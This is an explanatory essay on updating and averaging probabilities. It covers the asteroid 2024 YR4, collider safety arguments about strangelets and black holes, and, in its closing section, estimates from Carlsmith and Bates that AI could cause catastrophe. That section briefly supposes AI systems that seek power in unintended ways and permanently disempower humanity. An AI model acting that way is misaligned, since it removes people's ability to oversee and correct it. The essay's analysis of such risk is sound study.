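The probability of a lunar impact rose to 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid in May 2025. Debris from such an impact could have damaged satellites around the Earth. In the simulation by Wiegert and colleagues, 81 of the 410 clones that struck the Moon landed where more than a tenth of the escaping debris would reach the Earth. The probability that the asteroid would hit the Moon at such a place was therefore about 0.8%.

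No telescope on the ground could see the asteroid again before 2028, but Webb observed it on 18 and 26 February 2026. NASA (2026) used the new positions to rule out a lunar impact. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 km from the Moon's surface.

### Why the probability rose before it fell

The possible orbits of 2024 YR4 differed mainly in how far along its path the asteroid would be on the day of the encounter, so its possible positions formed a long, narrow strip. In mid-February 2025, when astronomers knew the asteroid's velocity to within about 0.3 metres per second, the strip was still more than 340,000 km long, according to Kennedy. If all positions had been equally probable, and the strip had run through the middle of the Earth, the chance of impact would have been the Earth's diameter of 12,756 km divided by the length of the strip, or 3.8%. The calculated chance was 2.1%, which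 suggests that the Earth was outside the densest part of the strip.

New observations shorten the strip. As long as the Earth is still inside the strip, it takes up a larger share of it, so the probability rises. ESA (2025) gave this explanation on the day of the peak, and added that the probability would quickly drop to 0 if the Earth fell outside the strip.

In a simplified version, the strip consists of 128 equally probable segments, each the size of the Earth, and the Earth occupies one of them. The probability of impact is 1/128, or 0.8%. The next set of observations rules out half of the strip. If the Earth is in the remaining half, the probability rises to 1/64, or 1.6%. If a second halving also leaves the Earth in the strip, the probability rises to 1/32, or 3.1%. If a third halving then removes the Earth's segment, the probability falls to 0, even though the asteroid's course has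 not changed.

Each halving is equally likely to keep or remove the Earth's segment, so the probability of impact either doubles or drops to zero, and on average it does not change. The chance that it rises from 0.8% to 3.1% is 1/4, and the chance that it rises to 100% is 1/128, which is the original probability of impact.

The rise looks more regular than it is because the asteroids that reach the news are those whose probability has already risen. In the simplified version, the probability drops to zero for half of all asteroids at the first halving, and hardly anyone hears of them. Nearly all of those that do reach the news drop to zero later. The larger asteroid Apophis briefly had a 2.7% chance of impact in 2004, until astronomers found images of it from three months before its discovery. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) calls a rise followed by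 a rapid fall a well understood pattern. That is a fair description of the cases people remember, but it doesn't mean that a newly listed asteroid's probability should rise on average.

### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

The balance between rises and falls does not depend on halving a strip. Let H be the claim that the asteroid will hit, and let E₁ to Eₘ be the possible results of tomorrow's observations, exactly one of which will occur. Someone who learns Eⱼ will change her credence in H to P(H | Eⱼ). By the law of total probability, her credence today is

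P(H) = P(E₁)P(H | E₁) + P(E₂)P(H | E₂) + … + P(Eₘ)P(H | Eₘ).

The right-hand side is the expected value of tomorrow's credence. This is Skyrms's martingale property, and it follows from the same theorem as the overall probability, with possible observations in place of scenarios. It holds if she will update on what she learns and will not forget or misread anything.

Someone who puts the probability of an impact at 3.1% should expect a 3.1% chance that complete knowledge of the orbit would raise her estimate to 100%, and a 96.9% chance that it would lower it to 0. She can be nearly sure that her estimate will end up lower, but she has no reason to lower it now, because the unlikely rise would be large enough to offset the likely fall.

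On 6 February 2025, when ESA put the probability of impact at 1.8%, it wrote that it expected the number to change in the coming weeks, "first rising and then falling", if the asteroid followed the pattern of earlier ones. If ESA had expected a rise on average, it should have raised the figure at once, but a rise can be the most likely next step even when the expected change is zero. Suppose the next observations had a 90% chance of taking the figure to 2.0% and a 10% chance of taking it to zero. A rise would be nine times as likely as a fall, and the expected value would still be 1.8%.

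The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Suppose the probability of impact starts at p and may later reach a higher value x. Once it is at x, the chance of impact is x. The chance of reaching x, multiplied by x, therefore cannot exceed p, so the chance of reaching x is at most p/x. On 4 February, Farnocchia presented simulations of how the probability might develop while the asteroid was still visible. The probability would probably drop below 0.1%, but in the worst case it would pass 20%. A probability that starts at 1.8% has at most a 9% chance of ever reaching 20%.

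A similar argument gives the expected frequency of such alarms. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, and Farnocchia inferred that one should reach an impact probability of 1% about once in 50 years. If the calculated probabilities are accurate, one in a hundred asteroids that reach 1% will hit, so alarms should be a hundred times as frequent as impacts. Alarms should be rarer than this if astronomers don't find every asteroid on a collision course early enough to raise one.

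### A forecast made before the last observations

In July 2025, Rivkin, de Wit and colleagues proposed observing the asteroid with Webb again. Their proposal, *Enabling early decision making for a possible lunar impact in 2032* (2025), gave an 80% chance that the probability of a lunar impact would fall below 1% and a 5% chance that it would rise above 30%. They expected the new observations to make the strip about ten times shorter.

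These numbers have to average to the probability at the time. If that probability was 4.3% and the top 5% of outcomes were all at exactly 30%, those outcomes would contribute 0.05 × 30%, or 1.5 points. The 80% of outcomes below 1% contribute between 0 and 0.8 points. The remaining 15% of outcomes must then supply 2.0 to 2.8 points, so their average has to be about 13% to 19%. With the proposal's rounded starting figure of 4%, the range is 11% to 17%. Since the top group was above 30%, the true average for the remaining 15% should be lower, by a third of a point for each point the top group's average is above 30%.

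The forecast passes this test, because outcomes between 1% and 30% can have an average in that range. It would have failed if the team had given an 80% chance of a figure below 1% and a 20% chance of one between 1% and 10%, because the average could then have been no more than 2.8%, which is below the current probability of 4.3%.

The published positions also make it possible to reconstruct the forecast. de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, give the best estimate before the new observations, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km along the strip. The asteroid would hit the Moon if its true position lay between 8,500 and 11,130 km from that estimate, in one particular direction. Under a normal curve, the chance of this is

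Φ(11,130 / 23,000) − Φ(8,500 / 23,000) = 0.686 − 0.644 = 0.042,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The result is close to NASA's 4.3%.

Suppose new observations will cut the standard deviation to 2,300 km. The new best estimate could fall anywhere along the old strip, and each position implies a new probability of lunar impact. Weighting these positions by their probabilities gives the following results.

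| New lunar probability | Chance of this result | Average within the group | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 79.1% | 0.03% | 0.03 points |
| 1% to 30% | 14.3% | 11.1% | 1.59 points |
| Above 30% | 6.6% | 38.5% | 2.54 points |
| All | 100% | | 4.16 points |

The chances are close to the team's 80% and 5%, and the contributions add up to the starting probability. More than half of that probability comes from the least likely group. Even the worst result would have left the chance of impact at about 43%, because a strip a tenth as long would still have been longer than the Moon is wide.

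The observations were more precise than planned. They reduced the uncertainty by a factor of 32, to 720 km, and the range of positions that would have meant an impact was nearly 28 standard deviations from the new estimate. With data this precise, the probability could have risen as high as 93% if the asteroid had been heading for the middle of that range. Better evidence moves the possible probabilities closer to 0 and 1 but doesn't change their average. Astronomers made the observations because a clear answer would help people decide what to do.

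The team had given the fall to zero an 80% chance, but one correct forecast is only weak evidence that the 80% was well judged. The fall also doesn't show that 4.3% was a mistake. NASA attributed the change to better precision, not to a shift in the asteroid's path, and de Wit and colleagues found the asteroid only half a standard deviation from its predicted position.

They also imagined a smaller asteroid, about 10 metres across, on exactly the same orbit as 2024 YR4. It would have become too faint for ground-based telescopes at the beginning of February 2025, when the probability of it hitting the Earth was above 1%. Without Webb, that probability would have stayed unchanged for years, while the probability for 2024 YR4 fell to zero. The two probabilities would have differed only because astronomers could observe 2024 YR4 for longer.

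### How good were the weights?

The weights on the orbits depend on how much astronomers trust each measurement. Giving a blurred early image more weight shifts the strip slightly and changes the probability. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) refitted the orbit of 2024 YR4 with revised weights for three groups of observations to check how the orbit and the impact probability would change.

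The monitoring centres faced the same problem while the probability was rising. In meetings between 21 and 23 January 2025, they compared the weights they gave to the data, the measurements they rejected as outliers and their allowances for timing errors. According to Farnocchia, they agreed that small differences were acceptable but that their estimates should all cross 1% at the same time. The difference between 3.1% and 2.8% on 18 February was probably one of these small differences, and it is much smaller than the disagreements over human-made hazards.

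*How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) raises a more basic objection, arguing that the early probability for a newly listed asteroid should take account of how rarely asteroids hit the Earth and how often monitoring systems find possible impacts that come to nothing. Such a probability is a reasonable guide for someone who knows only that an asteroid is on the list. But impacts are rare mainly because the Earth is a small target. Once observations have confined an asteroid to a strip that crosses the Earth, there is no reason to think that orbits that narrowly miss are more common, per kilometre of the strip, than orbits that hit. The rarity of impacts therefore gives little reason to lower the probability computed from the strip.

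Forces missing from the calculation could also distort the result. The final calculation included only gravity, but an asteroid also gets a tiny push from the heat it gives off after the Sun warms it. De Wit and colleagues estimated that this push might widen the strip by 5%, which did not change the answer. Three groups within the team measured the asteroid's position separately to guard against mistakes in reading the images, and their results agreed to within about 0.05 arcseconds. The asteroid was about 0.5 arcseconds from where it would have had to be to hit the Moon, so an error would have had to be about ten times as large as their disagreement to hide an impact.

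## The Large Hadron Collider: allowing for a flawed safety argument

The astronomers who tracked 2024 YR4 might have made a mistake in their theory, model or arithmetic, but a small chance of this would hardly have changed their answer. If there had been a one in a thousand chance that the calculation was unsound, the 3.1% probability of an Earth impact would have stayed between 3.09% and 3.20%. A small chance of a mistake matters much more when a calculation gives one in a billion, because the chance of a mistake may be far larger than the calculated probability.

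The physics laboratory CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator in a 27 km tunnel near Geneva, to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that the collisions would create something that destroyed the Earth, such as a growing black hole. Opponents filed lawsuits in Hawaii and in Europe to stop CERN from switching on the LHC in September 2008, according to *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* in Reason. CERN's physicists had published a detailed safety case. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked in *Probing the Improbable* how much reassurance such an argument can give.

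### A sound argument or a flawed one

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. No argument can fully allow for its own failure, so the reader has to do it. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the scenario in which the argument is sound and ¬A for the scenario in which it is flawed. The law of total probability then gives

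P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A).

The scenario in which the safety argument is flawed resembles the catch-all category in a list of hazards, since it covers every mistake that nobody has noticed. In one example, the argument looks very solid. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it were flawed, the risk of catastrophe would be only 1 in 1,000.

| Scenario | Weight | Conditional risk | Weight × risk |
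|---|---|---|---|
| Argument sound | 0.999 | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Argument flawed | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |

The overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the scenario in which the safety argument is flawed. Even if the report's figure were one in a trillion, or zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

Doubt about an argument can raise or lower the probability of catastrophe, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. It would lower the probability if the calculation had made catastrophe nearly certain. But when the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any risk assigned to the scenario where the argument is flawed will be higher, so doubt raises the total.

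### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics can pass for many problems even though it is not exactly true. They assume that arithmetic slips are independent of the other two, which gives

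P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

Each part has failed in well-known cases. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

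Ord and colleagues used retractions to estimate the overall rate of flawed arguments. One analysis of biomedical articles found that journals retract about 6 in 100,000, and estimated that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For calculation errors, the researchers looked at hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to get simple sums right. Studies suggest that patients receive the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but perhaps not by many orders of magnitude, so Ord and colleagues thought 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable error rate for a simple calculation.

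These rates come from medicine and biology, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the hard sciences may do better. The rates also depend on what counts as a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, but most were slips in rounding or copying, which would rarely overturn a conclusion with a wide margin of safety. Counting such slips as flaws raises P(¬A) and lowers P(X | ¬A), so both probabilities must be estimated using the same definition of a flaw.

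### A strangelet argument with 30 steps

Brookhaven National Laboratory had faced similar fears in 1999 over its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. A *strangelet* would be a lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. If stable strangelets with a negative charge existed, one could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole Earth. Theory suggests that any strangelets would be positively charged and harmless. The safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded such disasters.

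Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, wanted a limit on the risk that relied less on theory. They found a gap in the usual argument, which was that the Moon has survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays with energies like those at RHIC. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products fly on at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up in its next collision. A collider smashes two beams together head-on, so it might leave a strangelet almost at rest.

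They therefore considered rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in clouds of gas, end up inside new stars and eventually make them explode. A typical galaxy has only about five supernovae in a thousand years, which limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. With 20 billion collisions a year, the risk from RHIC would be below 2 in a billion per year.

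Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. The possibility of a flawed argument would then add more to the total risk than the calculated limit, unless the risk of catastrophe given a flaw was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

The paper did contain an error, though not in those steps. Dar and colleagues said their result showed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that a risk of up to 2 in a billion per year could add up, over 500 million years, to a high probability of destroying the Earth. The Brookhaven reviewers wrote in the first version of their paper that limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but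 removed such remarks after Kent criticised them. Kent also stresses that all these figures are upper limits rather than estimates; if current theory is right, the risk is zero.

### Survival as evidence

Many safety arguments rely on the fact that the Earth has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, showed that this evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed. This is an *observation selection effect*. Even if cosmic disasters sterilised a typical neighbourhood every 10,000 years, the few observers who existed would all live in places that had escaped so far. Ord and colleagues treat this as a real flaw in the safety case for RHIC, which had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw. The selection effect is less of a problem for the strangelet limit of Dar and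 colleagues, because people on Earth would survive most exploding stars and could count them.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. For black holes and strangelets, they used the survival of other planets and of very old stars. That doesn't work for *vacuum decay*, in which a bubble of lower-energy space spreads at the speed of light, because nobody could see a bubble before it arrived. For this they used the Earth's rather late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such bubbles were common, few regions would have lasted that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. They concluded that natural catastrophes of all these kinds happen to a planet less than once in a billion years. Using the Brookhaven review's figure that accelerators would cause at most a thousandth as many catastrophes as nature does, they put the annual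 risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, found a "fundamental error" in this correction. If catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate once they have formed, a planet that formed late is as likely as one that formed early to last until observers evolve, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the rate. The inference works only for catastrophes that also stop planets from forming. Vacuum decay plausibly does, and the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the Earth's formation date only for that case, so much of their result holds despite this objection.

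Kent's other objection is harder to answer. Under the Brookhaven reviewers' most cautious assumptions, accelerators might cause a tenth as many catastrophes as nature, which would make the limit one in 10 billion. Nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with one in a trillion. Giving them a weight of only 1% would double the overall limit. Ord and colleagues later generalized this reasoning.

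The history supports a high value for P(¬A), since experts overlooked a problem for years and the repair had its own problems. But it also suggests a low value for P(X | ¬A), because none of the mistakes gave anyone a positive reason to expect a disaster. Kent acknowledged in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that possible flaws in the astrophysical limits did not affect the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

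### Three lines of defence against black holes

The safety case on black holes also changed over time. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. When a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned a new analysis.

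Giddings and Mangano (2008) began *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* with the evaporation argument. According to quantum mechanics, anything that can decay will, unless a conserved quantity prevents it. No such quantity protects a black hole made from ordinary particles, so it should decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

If the black holes were stable instead, most would start out charged, because they come from collisions between charged quarks. Cosmic rays would have been making similar black holes for billions of years, and charged ones would have slowed and stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, yet both still exist. To be harmless in nature but dangerous in a collider, a black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allowed this.

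If the black holes were nevertheless stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth, but gravity might trap a slow one made by the LHC. Its growth would then depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its higher-dimensional form to the familiar one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would not grow significantly in the life of the solar system. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so no distance would put the Earth in danger.

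The selection effect weakens the appeal to the survival of the Earth and the Sun, but it doesn't affect the evidence from distant stars. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because the Earth is in danger only if all three arguments fail. The probability of that is

P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂ | ¬A₁) × P(¬A₃ | ¬A₁ and ¬A₂).

If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But Giddings and Mangano say that evaporation and the loss of charge follow from similar quantum principles. If the second argument had an even chance of failing when the first failed, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 20,000.

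The people who made the arguments were not independent either. Johnson notes that all five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) later used an improved method to carry out the same kind of analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful. Work by other people makes an undetected calculation error less likely, but it does less to rule out a fault in a shared theory.

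Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰, but Johnson explains that this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if physics allowed dangerous black holes. That figure is conditional on the model being right, so it doesn't measure the chance that the model is wrong.

### How small would the risk have to be?

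Ord and colleagues then asked what it would take for the LHC to be acceptable. The world had about 6.5 billion people at the time. If *l* is the largest acceptable number of expected deaths, P(X) must be no more than *l* / (6.5 × 10⁹). The contribution of the flawed scenario cannot exceed the total, so

P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ *l* / (6.5 × 10⁹).

With a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the right-hand side is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, which they considered very favourable to CERN, the risk given a flaw must be below about 0.15%, or 1 in 650. The table also shows stricter limits.

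| Acceptable expected deaths | Highest risk given a flaw, if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 | The same, if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 |
| 10 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 650,000 |

Kent would choose one of the lower rows. He calculates that Dar and colleagues' main limit, 2 in 100 million over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths, and he doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. None of these figures includes the loss of future generations, and including it would make the requirement far stricter.

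The estimate now depends on P(X | ¬A), and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. Some philosophers would refuse to give it a number at all. Ord and colleagues argue that a value below 0.15% would be too bold without a substantive argument, but a higher value also needs an argument, and they offer none. P(X | ¬A) is roughly the credence someone should have in X with the safety argument set aside. An argument with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can reduce that credence by a factor of at most about 1,000. It can lower a credence of 1 in 1,000 to about one in a million, or a credence of one in a million to about one in a billion.

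The starting credence can reasonably be low. A disaster requires suitable extra dimensions, black holes light enough for the LHC to make, no evaporation, loss of charge and rapid growth, as well as a mistake about white dwarfs. If each of the first five conditions had a one in four chance given those before it, their joint probability would be about 0.1%, which is under the 0.15% limit. The one in four chances are invented, and a single deep error in our physics could mean that several of the conditions hold together. Still, the example shows that the most lenient limit is not very hard to meet, although the stricter limits are.

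Ord told the magazine Reason, for a correction to its article, that he put the overall risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, that implies a risk of between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed. The upper end is hard to believe, since it means that one in ten undetected flaws of this kind would coincide with the destruction of the Earth. Ord and colleagues' argument shows that a figure like one in a billion shouldn't be taken at face value, but it doesn't establish that the LHC was too dangerous to run. The Earth's survival since 2008 doesn't settle the matter, because survival was almost certain on all these estimates.

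### Would the argument forbid everything?

Mangano was in the audience when Ord presented the argument at Oxford in July 2008. Reason quotes his objection: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that the analysis was meant only for experiments that threaten human survival, but he could not think of another example when Reason's correspondent asked for one. His reply explains why nobody needs to investigate an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire, but not why we are allowed to drop a pencil if we can't be completely certain that it won't destroy the world.

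The paper's better answer is that no plausible mechanism connects a falling pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. The LHC is different because published theories described how it might make black holes. Johnson makes the same distinction in reply to a physicist who joked that the collider had a minuscule quantum probability of producing dragons. Critics of the LHC worried about a specific mechanism, whereas the dragon argument applies equally to anything.

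The cancellation is a matter of degree, however. Kent allows that basic research has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that this chance need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Stopping the LHC could therefore have had a remote chance of preventing such a discovery. Mangano is also right that the 1 in 1,000 figure applies to almost any argument. The collider differs from the pencil in the risk given a flaw, which is the quantity with the least evidence.

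Ord and colleagues also considered two objections to their method. The first is that some chance of a flaw will always remain, so no experiment could ever be judged safe enough. They answer that each new independent argument shrinks this chance, which only has to become small compared with the stakes. The second is that their own paper may be flawed. They reply that readers should still average over the possibility that it is right. If there is a 90% chance that readers should accept a report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they should correct it to one in a million, the average is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. This reply is convincing, but it depends on an unlikely scenario dominating the average, which is the same feature that makes some people distrust the method.

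*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the related worry that, if tiny probabilities matter, people could justify prohibiting almost anything by claiming it might cause a large enough disaster. It responds that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, but this doesn't resolve the worry for colliders.

### The humble cosmologist

A thought experiment about a "humble cosmologist" turns this distrust into an objection to averaging. A journalist asks him how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that its makers will shut down. He says he has no idea, but when she presses him for numbers, he spreads his credence evenly over 100 orders of magnitude. He gives a weight of 1% to a risk between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1% to the next range, and so on up to a risk between 10% and 100%. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰. A few days later, a newspaper headline reports that he has predicted a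 1 in 230 chance of shutdown, which is the mean of his distribution.

The journalist's arithmetic is right. If the cosmologist's credence is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, the average is 1/(100 × ln 10), or 0.43%. The top range supplies 90% of it, the next range 9%, and the other 98 together 1%. The cosmologist protests that he only meant to express ignorance. He is offered a device that would certainly prevent a shutdown but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the universe. Going by the average, he should use it, which seems mad for a danger he has no evidence of. The objection is that averaging gives more weight to dangers that nobody can disprove, such as the shutdown of a simulation, than to dangers like asteroid impacts, most of which astronomers can rule out by observation.

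The objection does not show that he should report a different number. If he gives a 1% weight to a risk of at least 10%, his overall probability cannot be below 0.1%. If that seems absurd, he should ask whether he believes the 1%. Spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude expresses a definite opinion, and the average depends on an arbitrary choice of range. It would have been 1 in 23 if he had stopped at 10⁻¹⁰, and about 1 in 2,300 if he had gone on to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

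The thought experiment shows how easily a small weight, chosen out of politeness towards a speculative idea, can determine the result. The scenario in which a safety argument is flawed carries the same danger, although error rates give its weight some support, unlike the cosmologist's 1%. He should reconsider the top range first. If he cut its weight to 0.01% and moved the rest to the lowest range, his overall probability would fall to about 1 in 2,100, and the device would be more dangerous than the shutdown.

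## Step-by-step models of AI catastrophe: which average to report

In many arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, several things all have to happen, so a forecaster estimates the probability of each one and multiplies them. The forecaster is usually unsure of every estimate and can summarize that uncertainty in more than one way. For one set of survey answers, one kind of average gives a probability of catastrophe of nearly 10%, and another gives 1.6%.

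### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) wrote the best-known argument of this form, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how likely power-seeking AI systems are to permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a credence, assuming that all the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
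|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look attractive but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
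| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Because each credence is conditional on the earlier premises, multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

The chain is also a mixture of seven scenarios, one for a break at each of the six premises and one in which it holds throughout. The scenario in which it holds has a weight of 5.1% and a conditional risk of 1. The other six add risk only if there is another route to the catastrophe, and Carlsmith thinks there are some. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treated 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two, which means giving those six scenarios an average conditional risk of 1% to 2%.

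Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The estimate can double without a large change to any one premise, for example if both 40% credences rise to 57%.

Carlsmith also warned that the format can distort the answer. People may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, and this would lower the total more for arguments with more premises. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to about 35%. Merging premises only partly helps, because it can hide how many things have to happen. He tried to check his figures by restating the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well.

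### Uncertain factors in the Drake equation

Carlsmith calculates his total from one number for each premise. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, had already shown how misleading single numbers can be in a different chain of estimates. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when they could have arisen around so many stars. Discussions of it often use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors. These include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts.

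The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine independent factors to get the chance of a civilisation arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2, so its average is 0.1, and multiplying the nine averages gives a chance of one in a billion. With that chance at every star, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contained none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer repeatedly drew all nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

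The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The probability of an empty galaxy differs between them because it isn't proportional to the expected number. A galaxy with N expected civilisations has about an e⁻ᴺ chance of being empty, which is negligible when N is 100 and about 90% when N is 0.1. Almost all of the 21.45% therefore comes from draws in which N is small.

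Sandberg and colleagues then drew each factor in the real equation at random from published estimates. N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, and it was below 1 in 30% of draws. Their own distributions, which allow for great uncertainty about how easily life begins, gave a mean of 27 million, a median of 0.32 and a 52% chance that N is below 1. Both chances are high enough that an empty galaxy should not surprise us much.

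This also bears on human extinction. If civilisations were common but we saw none, one explanation would be that they tend to destroy themselves, and ours might too. Sandberg and colleagues calculated how the absence of visible aliens should change their distributions. Depending on the kind of evidence, it lowered the median fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of 2 at most. The absence of visible aliens is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

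Their probability of being alone is an arithmetic mean. For convenience, they approximate it as the chance that N is below 1, but they note that the exact figure is the average of e⁻ᴺ over the whole distribution. Their method gives no reason to replace the mean of a set of *probabilities* with a median or a geometric mean.

### Bates's simulation

In 2022 a philanthropic organisation called the Future Fund held an essay contest on the future of AI. It estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its plans. One entry, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Alex Bates, 2022), applied the method of Sandberg and colleagues to Carlsmith's model.

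Bates, a health economist, adapted the premises to the Fund's question. Because the question assumes that AGI exists, Bates removed the first premise and the 2070 deadline. Bates also added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task, then surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

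| Step, given the steps before it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the means to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone, permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
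| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The simulation used the full range of respondents' answers to each question instead of the average. In each of 5,000 runs, it randomly picked one answer to each of the six questions and multiplied them. The product was below 1% in 33.2% of the runs and above 35% in 7.6%. It was below 3% in slightly more than half, so Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below the Fund's threshold. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

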